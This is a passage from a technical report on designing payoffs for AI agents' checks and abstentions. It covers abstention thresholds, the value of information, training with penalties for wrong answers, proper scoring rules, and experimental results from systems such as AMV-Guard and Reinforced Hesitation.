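Even when checks don't have to work in pairs, the best plan may not start with the most informative question. Suppose the bridge's designer is equally likely to be any of eight engineers, numbered 1 to 8. For each of the groups {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {1, 6} and {2, 7}, the system can ask whether the designer is in that group. A greedy system, which always picks the question with the largest information gain, starts with {1, 2, 3, 4} because it halves the list. But no remaining question splits either half evenly, so the system needs 3.25 questions on average to identify the designer. Starting with {1, 2, 3} reduces the average to 3.125.

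Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, compared language models with an exact planner in games of this kind. A model had to identify a hidden item, such as an animal or a car, by asking about one listed attribute at a time. The tables held from 25 to 300 items, and all answers were truthful. The planner used a version of the recursive equation that minimizes the expected number of further questions:

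Cost(*C*) = min over questions of [ 1 + Σ (|*C*ᵣ| / |*C*|) × Cost(*C*ᵣ) ]

Here *C* is the set of items still possible, and *C*ᵣ is the subset that would remain after answer *r*. The cost is zero once one item is left or no question can separate those that remain. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made steady progress but asked more questions than the planner. The models chose their own questions, so this result doesn't measure how much a greedy rule would lose in these games.

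Wang and colleagues give a more direct comparison, using 2,000 simulated cases with several checks of varying price and reliability. They measured regret, the expected payoff lost relative to the exact planner. Regret was 0.075 for a set of checks fixed in advance and 0.043 for one-step lookahead, which chose again after every result. The exact planner ran more than one check in 38% of cases, compared with 7% for one-step lookahead, but it spent less on checking, 2.5 units per case instead of 4.0. This suggests that it often combined cheap checks where one-step lookahead ran a single expensive one. Both completed about 81% of cases safely, so most of the exact planner's advantage came from lower spending.

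### Giving the model calibrated probabilities

Calibrate-Then-Act, by Ding and colleagues, leaves the calculation to the language model. A separate procedure estimates the probabilities that matter for the task. The model receives these estimates and the penalty for each action in its prompt, then reasons about what to do.

They first checked that a model could do this reasoning. On 100 box problems, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, followed the reference policy 94% of the time when it received the probabilities and could reason before acting. It did so 23% of the time without the probabilities, and 20% of the time when it had the probabilities but could not reason first. Average reward is a safer measure because the reference policy is not always the best one. It was 0.625 with both probabilities and reasoning, and below 0.48 when either was missing.

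For factual questions, the model could answer from memory or first retrieve a document. The ideal rule is to retrieve when

γ × P(right after retrieval) ≥ P(right from memory)

A right answer earns 1 from memory and γ after retrieval. In the test, the model was right 57.8% of the time when it always retrieved. If γ is 0.5, retrieving therefore earns about 0.29 on average, so the rule is to retrieve whenever the chance of being right from memory is at most 0.29.

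The rule needs a reliable estimate of that chance. Ding and colleagues obtained one with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. This correction reduced the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. On 1,000 questions with varying γ, the model earned an average reward of 0.293 with the corrected probabilities and 0.283 without them, compared with 0.213 for always retrieving and 0.226 for never retrieving. Most of the improvement over these fixed policies therefore came from letting the model choose, and the corrected probabilities added a little more.

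The comparison with reinforcement learning comes from the file-reading task. A small predictor estimated each file's format from its name, and the researchers trained one copy of the model with these estimates and one without.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.229 |
| Prompting with estimated probabilities | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning with estimated probabilities | 0.268 |

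The last gain is 3.5%, and was statistically significant at two of the four settings for the relative penalties on testing and running code. The difference in behaviour was clearer. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone always tested at least one feature of the file before running any code, even when running code first would have incurred a smaller penalty. The model trained with the estimates changed the order of its actions as the penalties changed.

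Poor estimates removed the benefit. When the researchers replaced the predictor's output with equal probabilities for every format, the average reward fell to 0.251, slightly below reinforcement learning alone. Estimates that were confidently wrong reduced it to 0.203.

### Calculating the value of checks in AMV-Guard

Wang and colleagues put the calculation in a separate program, AMV-Guard, which sits between an agent and its tools. It is designed for agents that store facts from earlier sessions, some of which may be out of date. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, such as sending a message, AMV-Guard identifies the stored facts the action depends on. It uses features such as each fact's age and source to estimate the chance that the fact is wrong, and then decides whether to approve the action, check a fact or abstain.

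The program first looks one step ahead for a check with positive net value. If it finds none, it looks two steps ahead, and if it still finds none, it stops checking. It then approves the action only if the expected loss is no greater than the loss from abstaining, and both the expected loss and the probability of serious harm are below fixed limits. If a check shows that a required fact is almost certainly wrong, the agent has to propose a new action.

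The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents use tools such as contacts, messages and phone settings. The agent first stored facts it had observed. The researchers then made a hidden change to the environment, or left it alone, and recorded the first action the agent proposed from memory. Some changes were irrelevant to the action, and some could not be checked. In other cases, the available checks were unreliable or contradicted each other, or the agent could choose between an unreliable check that used fewer resources and a reliable one that used more. The test set contained 640 cases, each run three times with different random check results.

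| Method | Harmful actions approved | Average checking cost | Cases where an action went ahead | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Run all available checks | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Adapted Calibrate-Then-Act | 63.6% | 0.12 | 96.9% | 67.7% |
| Checks chosen in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |
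| Exact planner | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard, which recalculates after each result, reduced the cost of checking by 34% compared with choosing the checks in advance from the same information. Neither approach approved any harmful actions, so the recalculation did not account for the safety. The limits on expected loss and harm probably did more for safety, since running all available checks without those limits still let through harmful actions in 23.7% of cases. AMV-Guard's harm rate was 7.0% when the researchers also counted harm from mistakes in the agent's own planning.

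AMV-Guard matched the exact planner on every measure, but both used the same estimated probabilities and the same list of relevant facts. The match therefore shows that looking two steps ahead was enough for these cases, but not that the estimates were right.

On separate development data, one-step lookahead alone approved only 17% of the safe actions, because many actions depended on more than one fact and no single check could justify going ahead. Adding the two-step calculation raised this to 100%, still with no harmful approvals, and increased the average checking cost from 0.06 to 1.21.

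Calibration also mattered. When the program used raw confidence figures instead of corrected ones, it ran no checks and approved harmful actions in 65.8% of cases. The overconfident system in the bridge example made the same error.

The results were weaker in AppWorld, a second simulated environment, where the researchers tested a simplified version without the two-step calculation. This version spent 21% less on checks than the one that chose them in advance, but it completed fewer tasks (28.0% versus 30.5%) and approved harmful actions in 7.9% of cases. These differences are uncertain because the test included only 100 tasks.

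### Calculating whether to ask the user

Questions to a user are harder to value than database lookups because the system has to guess what the user might say. In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want, predicts the answers to several closed questions, and estimates how each answer would change those probabilities. The language model supplies every number for this one-step lookahead, and the system asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value.

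The researchers compared their method with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. They tuned these alternatives separately for each price, while their own method needed no tuning. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a guessing game that mixed animals and medical conditions, the method earned 5.01 at a price of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative, but at a price of 0.20 it earned −0.96, while asking nothing earned 0. A system with accurate estimates should not do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model must have overestimated what its questions were worth.

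Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a similar calculation that also accounts for the chance that the user will correct a wrong answer without being asked. The model proposes several interpretations of the request, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates what the user would say under each. In tests on ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4-mini, a version that chose its clarifying questions by information gain was about as accurate but asked considerably more of them, as the difference between information gain and value would suggest.

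In the household planning task, a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% of users' preferences. When the calculated method had examples of other users to draw on, it satisfied 56% to 59% and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. But the fine-tuned model had learned to imitate a system that already knew the preferences, and its training did not penalize questions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do if each question reduced its reward.

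### Calculate or train

A designer can have the system calculate the value of each check at run time, or train the policy with a reward that includes a penalty for each check.

With calculation, a change in prices takes effect immediately. If a search becomes ten times more expensive, the designer changes one number, whereas a trained policy may need retraining unless it has learned to respond to prices stated in its prompt. A person can also inspect the probabilities and payoffs behind a decision. But somebody has to supply those numbers, along with a list of the possible checks and their reliability. In the AMV-Guard and question-asking experiments, bad estimates led to both too few checks and too many.

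A trained policy doesn't need an explicit model of each check, because its reward reflects what happens after the check, including any mistakes the system makes in interpreting the result. The reward also covers the whole episode, so training can in principle discover plans that need several checks.

Whether it discovers them in practice depends on what the system tries. In the parcel example, a policy that runs one check and then abstains loses 0.1 every time. Running the first check raises the average reward only if the policy follows a good result with the second check more than a third of the time. Training could therefore discourage the first check before the system has learned what to do after it, although each successful pair of checks would encourage it. The file-reading experiment shows a different failure, in which the trained policy settled on one order of actions regardless of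 the penalties for them.

That experiment is also the only one here that trained a policy on a reward that included a penalty for checks. Training worked better than prompting with estimated probabilities, and adding those probabilities to training worked better still, which supports combining the two approaches. The evidence is thin, because the experiment covered one small model on an artificial task and the second improvement was small. For designers who train the policy, it supports supplying calibrated probabilities as an input, stating the penalties in the prompt and varying them during training.

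## Setting payoffs for right, wrong and withheld answers

A designer training the policy has to start by setting the payoffs for the final answer. The wrong-answer penalty, *w*, matters most because it determines how sure the system should be before it answers and largely determines how much a check is worth.

### The abstention threshold

Suppose no check is available and the system believes its draft is right with probability *b*. Giving the draft earns 1 with probability *b* and −*w* otherwise, while abstaining earns 0. The system should therefore answer when

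*b* − *w*(1 − *b*) > 0, or equivalently *b* > *w*/(1 + *w*)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. In the bridge example, the penalty *w* is 2, so the threshold is two thirds, and the system's belief of 0.70 is just above it. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer.

This rule appears in C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of character-recognition machines that can reject a character instead of guessing. The machine rejects a character when the probability of its most likely reading falls below a fixed threshold that depends on the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct reading. With the payoffs used here, that threshold is *w*/(1 + *w*). Moving it trades errors for rejections at a known rate. At a penalty of 2, for example, raising the threshold slightly withholds drafts that are right two times in three. For every three drafts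 withheld, the system gives up two points for right answers and avoids a two-point penalty for a wrong one, so it gains nothing by raising the threshold further.

Kalai and colleagues proposed the same rule for tests of language models in their 2025 preprint. In each question, they would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For *t* = 0.75, they list a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3. Some examinations, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have similarly penalized wrong answers, but most tests of language models do not. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

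A confidence target is often easier to choose than a penalty. People may struggle to say how many right answers would make up for one wrong one, but they can usually say how sure a system should be before it answers. The designer can then convert that target into a penalty with the same formula.

If abstaining earns a reward of *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (*w* + *a*)/(1 + *w*). Rewarding abstention therefore raises the threshold, and penalizing it lowers the threshold.

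### How the penalty changes the value of a check

The same payoffs also determine the value of a check. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the system in the bridge example should give its draft even after a "wrong" verdict, because a 0.206 chance of being right is better than no chance. The check then has zero value because its verdict cannot change the decision.

As the penalty *w* rises, the check first becomes useful for stopping wrong drafts. Out of 100 drafts, it stops 27 wrong ones and 7 right ones, so its value per question is 0.27*w* − 0.07. This formula applies from a penalty of about 0.26, below which the system would answer even after a "wrong" verdict, to about 2.33. Above 2.33, the system would abstain without the check, so the check becomes useful for releasing right drafts instead. It releases 63 right ones and 3 wrong ones, so its value is 0.63 − 0.03*w*. This reaches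 zero at a penalty of 21, above which the system would abstain even after a "right" verdict.

| Wrong-answer penalty | Threshold for answering | Payoff of answering now | Value of the check | Best action at a price of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.07 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Check |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.47 | Check |
| 5 | 0.83 | −0.80 | 0.48 | Check |
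| 10 | 0.91 | −2.30 | 0.33 | Check |
| 20 | 0.95 | −5.30 | 0.03 | Abstain |

If the check deducts 0.1 from the reward, the system should answer at once when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.63, check when it is between 0.63 and about 17.7, and abstain without checking when it is higher. The check's value peaks at 0.56, so with a deduction larger than that, checking would not be worthwhile at any penalty.

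A very large penalty therefore doesn't make a system more diligent. A designer who set *w* to 50 to encourage careful checking would instead reward the system for looking nothing up and withholding its answer.

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the check is worth nothing only if it cannot lead to a better answer. If there were only two possible engineers, the system could switch to the other one after a "wrong" verdict and would be right 90% of the time instead of 70%, so the check would be worth 0.20. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else can therefore teach a system to run searches that find answers, but not checks that only expose bad drafts. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a reward still favours guessing whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

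### Three regimes

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. In their example, an agent has a shipping address stored sixty days ago. The agent might reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but confirm the address before sending something valuable, and refuse to send the valuable item if it can't confirm the address. The address and the agent's confidence in it are the same each time, so confidence alone cannot determine whether to check.

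Their proposition uses losses instead of payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that the fact is false, κ the loss from abstaining, *c* the price of the check, and θ the loss from acting on a false fact. There are two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂. The agent should act when θ is below θ₁, check when it is between the two, and abstain when it is θ₂ or more. The thresholds satisfy

κ/*p*⁻ ≤ θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ κ/*p*⁺

where *p*⁻ is the probability that the fact is false after the check contradicts it, and *p*⁺ is the same probability after the check confirms it. In the bridge example, abstaining loses 1 compared with a right answer, and a wrong answer loses 1 + *w*. The outer limits of 1.26 and 22 are then the penalties of 0.26 and 21 at which the check's value reaches zero.

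The proposition assumes one check that is equally reliable whether the fact is true or false, and an agent that minimizes expected loss without extra safety limits. If the penalty for checking is too high, the middle range, where checking is best, disappears and the agent goes straight from acting to abstaining. With an imperfect check, a large enough loss always makes immediate abstention best. With a perfect check, no loss is large enough to do this if the penalty for checking is below (1 − *p*)κ, which is 0.7 in the bridge example. Above that threshold, even a perfect check is never worth running.

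The limit of one check affects when the system should answer. Suppose it could consult two independent sources, with 0.1 deducted from its payoff for each, and answered only when both sources marked its answer right. At a penalty of 20, its average payoff would be 0.34, whereas a system with one source should abstain. Adding the second source raises the penalty at which abstaining immediately becomes the best choice from about 17.7 to about 134. A designer who wants both a severe penalty and useful answers therefore has to provide either a more reliable check or several independent ones.

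### Training with three payoffs

Two sets of experiments trained small language models with separate payoffs for right, wrong and withheld answers. Neither included checks, so they tested only the choice between answering and abstaining.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the payoff for "I don't know". They trained two models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on about 8,000 examples. The table shows the results on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, along with the threshold implied by each set of payoffs.

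| Payoff for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Both models moved in the direction the theory predicts. With a payoff of −0.5 for abstaining, neither model abstained, and neither should have, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. With a payoff of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% before training to 10%, and its right answers fell from 67.5% to 48%. Roughly half of the answers it withheld would therefore have been right, below the 65% needed to justify answering.

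Granite stopped answering altogether when the payoff for withholding an answer was 0.3. It had been right on only 47% of questions before training, so always abstaining would have been its best policy if it could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. But it could to some extent, since at a payoff of 0 it was right on about 71% of the questions it answered. Training did not preserve that policy, although at 0.3 it would have averaged about 0.32 per question, slightly more than the 0.30 from never answering. The test set contained only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

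On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know", so training had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model still never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried training the model first on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with a payoff of −0.5 for abstaining, this version was right on 35% of problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. They present this as a large reduction in wrong answers with a modest loss of accuracy. But under the payoffs, it earned about −0.11 per problem, while the version that never abstained was right on 66% and earned 0.32. A designer who compared only the number of wrong answers could therefore choose the version with the lower average payoff.

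Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, held the payoff for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty for wrong answers, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest were hard.

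With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got the remaining 3% wrong. The models trained with penalties of 1 to 5 abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they were not abstaining at random. At a penalty of 10, the model at one point abstained on about 90% of puzzles, then settled at around 40%.

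At a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle and never recovered. Unlike in the Granite experiment, this lost a lot of reward. The model trained at a penalty of 10 still earned 0.56 per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20, compared with 0 for abstaining on everything. The model could learn a better policy, but did not do so when trained under the higher penalty. Raising the penalty gradually might avoid this, though the experiment did not test that.

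### Whether models follow stated penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues tested a simpler approach, which was to state the penalty in the prompt and let an existing model adjust. They told 11 leading models of 2025 that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. On school mathematics problems, the models hardly ever abstained, even at a penalty of 100, where answering calls for at least 99% confidence. Their error rates barely changed either.

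*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* found a slightly larger response in the three 2024 models it tested. On hard science questions, they refused 1–2% of the time when a wrong answer lost no points and 5–22% of the time when it lost 8. They also erred the other way, refusing some questions when even a random guess had a positive expected payoff. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, they still answered most of the questions.

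Splitting the task into separate calls for the answer, the confidence and the decision improved the scores. At a penalty of 8, the average score of six models on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31. But a system that refused every question would have scored 0, so the models were still answering far too often.

Other evidence suggests that models respond to instructions about risk. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B abstained more often as the confidence threshold in its instructions rose. Without such an instruction, the model tended to abstain when its confidence fell below 38.6%, which would be the right policy if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.6. The difference may arise because a model given a threshold doesn't have to work it out from the payoffs.

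### Training one model for many penalties

A fixed penalty produces a model suited to one level of risk. Mohamadi and colleagues argue that a model of limited size can't serve every level and has to specialize. Kalai and colleagues had suggested that one model could be best at all levels if each question states its threshold. An early attempt by Wu and colleagues to train such a model failed because the model behaved nearly the same whatever target it was given.

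In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace this failure to how GRPO, the usual training algorithm, scales rewards. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half of the responses in a group are right and half are wrong, the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects training only in groups that contain right, wrong and withheld answers, and such groups were rare.

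Without the division, the scores in this example are +1 and −1 at a penalty of 1, and +5 and −5 at a penalty of 9. The penalty now matters, but questions with high targets can dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the payoffs for a question by a factor that shrinks as its target rises, which leaves the threshold unchanged. They introduce this factor gradually, because applying it in full from the start made the model stop distinguishing between targets.

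Qwen3-4B was trained on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions with targets from 0 to 0.9. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. A single small model can therefore adjust to the stated risk, contrary to the argument that its limited size would prevent this. Accuracy at the highest target was still well short of 90%, and the shortfall was largest on obscure factual questions, where the model was often confident in wrong answers.

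The finding also matters for designers who use a single fixed penalty, because the same division can keep the penalty's size from affecting training. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO that omits the division, which may be one reason their penalties had such clear effects.

### Whether to pay for abstention

Designers disagree about what a withheld answer should earn. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) favour giving it partial credit. Their method changes only the prompt, which tells the model it will get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also asks the model for its confidence and gives it principles about honesty. On questions about little-known facts, GPT-5 mini answered almost everything with a plain prompt and was wrong 53% of the time. With the *I-CALM* prompt, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those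 answers were wrong.

Zong and colleagues also made the model guess after each abstention, to see what it had withheld. Counting these guesses, the model had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and given 81% of its right ones. The announced payoff affected the choice between answering and abstaining more than any other part of the prompt.

When no checks are available, rewarding abstention is equivalent to penalizing wrong answers more heavily. Payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining become 1, −2.33 and 0 after subtracting 0.4 from each and dividing by 0.6. The confidence threshold for answering stays at 0.7. Under GRPO, the two versions would produce identical training updates, because the algorithm removes any constant or factor common to all the rewards.

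This is no longer true once checks carry a penalty. The same conversion turns a penalty of 0.1 into 0.167, so rewarding abstention also increases the penalty for every check relative to what the check can gain.

In the bridge example, the effect depends on the size of the reward for abstaining and how sure the system is of its draft. At a belief of 0.70, the system should run the check unless that reward exceeds about 0.71. Above that, abstaining at once earns more, although the check would have let the system answer 66 questions in 100 and get 63 of them right. At a belief of 0.40, a reward of 0.4 is enough to make the system skip the check, because abstaining earns 0.40 and checking first earns 0.37 after the deduction. Yet the check would have allowed an answer 42% of the time, and 86% of those answers would have been right.

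In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents whose tools sometimes failed. In some episodes the agent could retry a tool or switch to another. In others every route was blocked, and the agent should hand the task over. The researchers gave no reward for stopping correctly because they were concerned that agents would learn to stop too early. A completed task earned up to 1 and an uncompleted one earned at most 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent had taken.

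This reward avoids premature stopping but has no specific penalty for a wrong outcome. Chen and colleagues used instructions and practice with impossible tasks to teach agents when to stop, and do not claim that the reward taught this. Their main tests of the trained agents left out the impossible tasks. In the bridge example, a reward that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else would lead the system to submit its draft without checking, however doubtful the draft was.

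A compromise is to reward abstention only when no worthwhile check remains. AMV-Guard follows a similar rule when it runs, but Wang and colleagues did not use that rule as a training reward. The table compares the compromise with the alternatives in the bridge example, using the original payoffs to judge whether the check is worthwhile. The figures in brackets are average payoffs to a user who loses 2 from a wrong answer and gains nothing from an abstention.

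| Belief that the draft is right | Abstaining earns 0 | Abstaining earns 0.4 | Abstaining earns 0.4 only if no worthwhile check remains | Only a right answer earns anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Answer (0.70) | Check (0.69) | Check (0.69) | Answer (0.70) |
| 0.7 | Check (0.47) | Check (0.47) | Check (0.47) | Answer (0.10) |
| 0.4 | Check (0.14) | Abstain (0) | Check (0.14) | Answer (−0.80) |
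| 0.3 | Check (0.03) | Abstain (0) | Check, then abstain (−0.10) | Answer (−1.10) |

The condition restores the check at a belief of 0.4, but at 0.3 it leads the system to run the check and ignore the result. The system must run the check to collect the reward for abstaining, but even after a "right" verdict, answering is worth only 0.38, less than the 0.40 for abstaining. The condition is also hard to enforce, because ordinary logs don't show which checks were worthwhile.

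A reward of 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer gives the best result in every row, because those payoffs match the user's interests. Abstention does not need a bonus, since answering with a doubtful draft already has a negative expected reward. A bonus would not have helped Granite with the mathematics problems either, because a model that never abstains never receives it.

Rewarding an abstention makes sense when the abstention itself is useful, for example because it passes the question to a librarian who will find the answer. If that is worth 0.4 to the user, a system with 0.4 confidence in its answer should abstain at once, and without the reward it would run a needless check.

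If a question isn't passed on after the model abstains, abstaining early can lose a correct answer that another attempt would have found. Mohamadi and colleagues took a model trained with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and had it retry each puzzle whenever it abstained, up to 64 attempts in all. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while the share it got wrong rose from about 3% to about 7%. If wrong answers carried a penalty of 2 in scoring these results, the extra attempts would still raise the average payoff by about 0.07 per puzzle, before any deduction for the attempts themselves. Above a penalty of about 3.75, they would lower it, and the first abstention should be final.

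## Scoring stated confidence so that gathering evidence pays

With payoffs only for answering and abstaining, the system's choice shows only which side of the threshold its belief is on. A user who receives the bridge draft can't tell whether the system gives it a 68% or a 98% chance of being right. The designer can ask the system to state that probability with its draft, and add a score based on the stated probability and whether the draft was right. The score also gives the system a reason to run checks, since on average it scores higher when it can honestly state a probability nearer to 0 or 1.

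### Why honest reporting earns the most

A proper scoring rule is a score for stated probabilities whose expected value is highest when the system reports its true belief. The best-known example is the quadratic score, 1 − (*q* − *a*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *a* is 1 if the draft is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error in this formula is called the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. If the system's true belief is *b*, its average squared error is

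*b*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *b*)*q*² = *b*(1 − *b*) + (*q* − *b*)²

The report affects only the last term, which is smallest when *q* equals *b*. In the bridge example, honestly reporting 0.70 earns 0.79 on average, while claiming 0.95 earns 0.73.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It equals ln *q* if the draft is right and ln(1 − *q*) if the draft is wrong, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more than the quadratic score does. Stating 0.999 for a wrong draft scores −6.9, whereas the quadratic score never falls below 0.

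In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that every proper rule corresponds to a convex curve, meaning one whose slope never decreases. For any fixed report, the expected score plotted against the true belief is a straight line. At each belief, an honest system's expected score lies on the highest of these lines, and these highest points form the convex curve. The reverse also holds, so a designer can derive a proper rule from any convex curve. The score for a report comes from the line that touches the curve at that report. The line's height at a belief of 1 is the score if the draft is right, and its height at 0 is the score if the draft is wrong.

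### What a check adds to the score

Let H(*b*) be the expected score of an honest system with belief *b*. Since a check leaves the average belief unchanged, the gain from it is the average rise of the curve:

gain = Σ P(*r*) × H(*b* after *r*) − H(*b*)

The gain is never negative for a convex curve. It is zero if the belief before the check and every possible belief after it lie on the same straight stretch of the curve. This is Good's theorem again, with the choice of report in place of the choice of action.

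In the bridge example, the system's expected quadratic score is 0.790 without the check. With the check, it is 0.957 after a "right" verdict and 0.837 after a "wrong" one, which average to 0.916, a gain of 0.126. The expected logarithmic score rises from −0.611 to −0.295, a gain of 0.316.

Suppose the penalty for running the check were 0.2 instead of 0.1. Running it would lower the average reward by 0.074 under the quadratic score and raise it by 0.116 under the logarithmic one. Training would therefore discourage the check under the quadratic score and encourage it under the logarithmic one, although both scores reward honest reporting.

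Much of this difference comes from the scale of the scores. Doubling the quadratic score raises the gain to 0.252, which is enough to justify the check. Using base-2 logarithms raises the logarithmic gain to 0.456, the check's information gain in bits. Multiplying a score by a positive constant never changes which report is best, so requiring honest reports does not determine the scale. The designer has to set it by comparing the gains with the penalties for checks, rather than by copying a standard formula.

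Rescaling these scores cannot make them match what the check is worth to the user. The table compares the gains with the value of the bridge check under the original payoffs, in which a wrong answer loses 2.

| Belief before the check | Value to the user | Quadratic gain | Logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.160 | 0.368 |
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.126 | 0.316 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.035 | 0.146 |
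| 0.95 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.080 |

To match the user's value, the quadratic score would have to be multiplied by about 3.7 at a belief of 0.70, but by 2.2 at 0.50. At a belief of 0.90, the logarithmic score would justify a check with a penalty of 0.1, even though the check is worth less than that to the user. Both scores also reward checks that cannot change the decision, because their curves bend everywhere. For example, the archive search cannot change the decision, but it raises the expected quadratic score by 0.007.

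If the designer adds a confidence score to the existing payoffs for answering and abstaining, the system's gain from a check is the sum of its gains under both. With the quadratic score, the bridge check would bring 0.47 + 0.126, or about 0.60, so the system would run it for any penalty up to 0.60, even though the check saves the user only 0.47. That may be reasonable if the user also benefits from a more accurate probability. Otherwise, the designer should give the confidence score a small weight.

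### The best rule for a known check

Economists and computer scientists have studied which proper scoring rule gives the strongest reason to gather evidence. In their usual model, a principal pays an agent for a forecast, and the agent can first pay for a signal, which corresponds to a check. The best rule depends on what limits the payments, because without a limit the principal could scale up the payments under any rule until the check was worthwhile.

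Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, limit every payment to a fixed range. They assume one signal, an agent who maximizes average payment, and a principal who knows how the signal could change the agent's belief. With two possible outcomes, the best rule has a V-shaped curve whose lowest point is at the agent's starting belief.

Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give a version of this rule with payments between 0 and 1. For a starting belief of 0.70, it works like a choice between two bets:

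| Stated probability that the draft is right | Payment if the draft is right | Payment if the draft is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or more | 1 | 0 |
| Below 0.70 | 0.57 | 1 |

Without a check, both bets earn an average reward of 0.70, so it doesn't matter which one the system chooses. After the bridge check, the system knows which to choose, and its average reward rises to 0.94. This gain of 0.24 is almost twice what the quadratic score offers with rewards in the same range, so the check is worth making even if it reduces the reward by 0.2. The logarithmic score cannot be scaled to this range because its penalties have no lower limit.

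The payoffs for answering and abstaining work similarly. An ideal system's expected payoff is zero up to a belief of two thirds and then rises in a straight line. The bridge check is worth most when the system starts at that belief, because the payoff curve has a kink there.

One drawback of V-shaped rules is that all reports on the same side of the kink earn the same score for a given outcome. The system has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to distinguish 0.75 from 0.95. The designer can give it one by mixing in a little of the quadratic score, and the result is still proper because a weighted average of proper rules is proper. A mixture of 90% V-shaped and 10% quadratic has a single best report for every belief, and the bridge check still gains 0.23.

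The other drawback is that the designer must know the system's starting belief. With the kink at 0.70, a system that starts at 0.90 gains only 0.05 from the check. The designer can't fix this by asking the system for its starting belief and placing the kink there, because the system could then earn more without a check by misstating that belief.

### The best rule under partial knowledge

Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, study a principal who knows only a set of possible signals and starting beliefs. They look for the rule with the largest worst-case gain over that set. Their limit on payments is also looser, requiring an honest agent's expected payment to lie between 0 and 1, which allows large penalties for unlikely mistakes.

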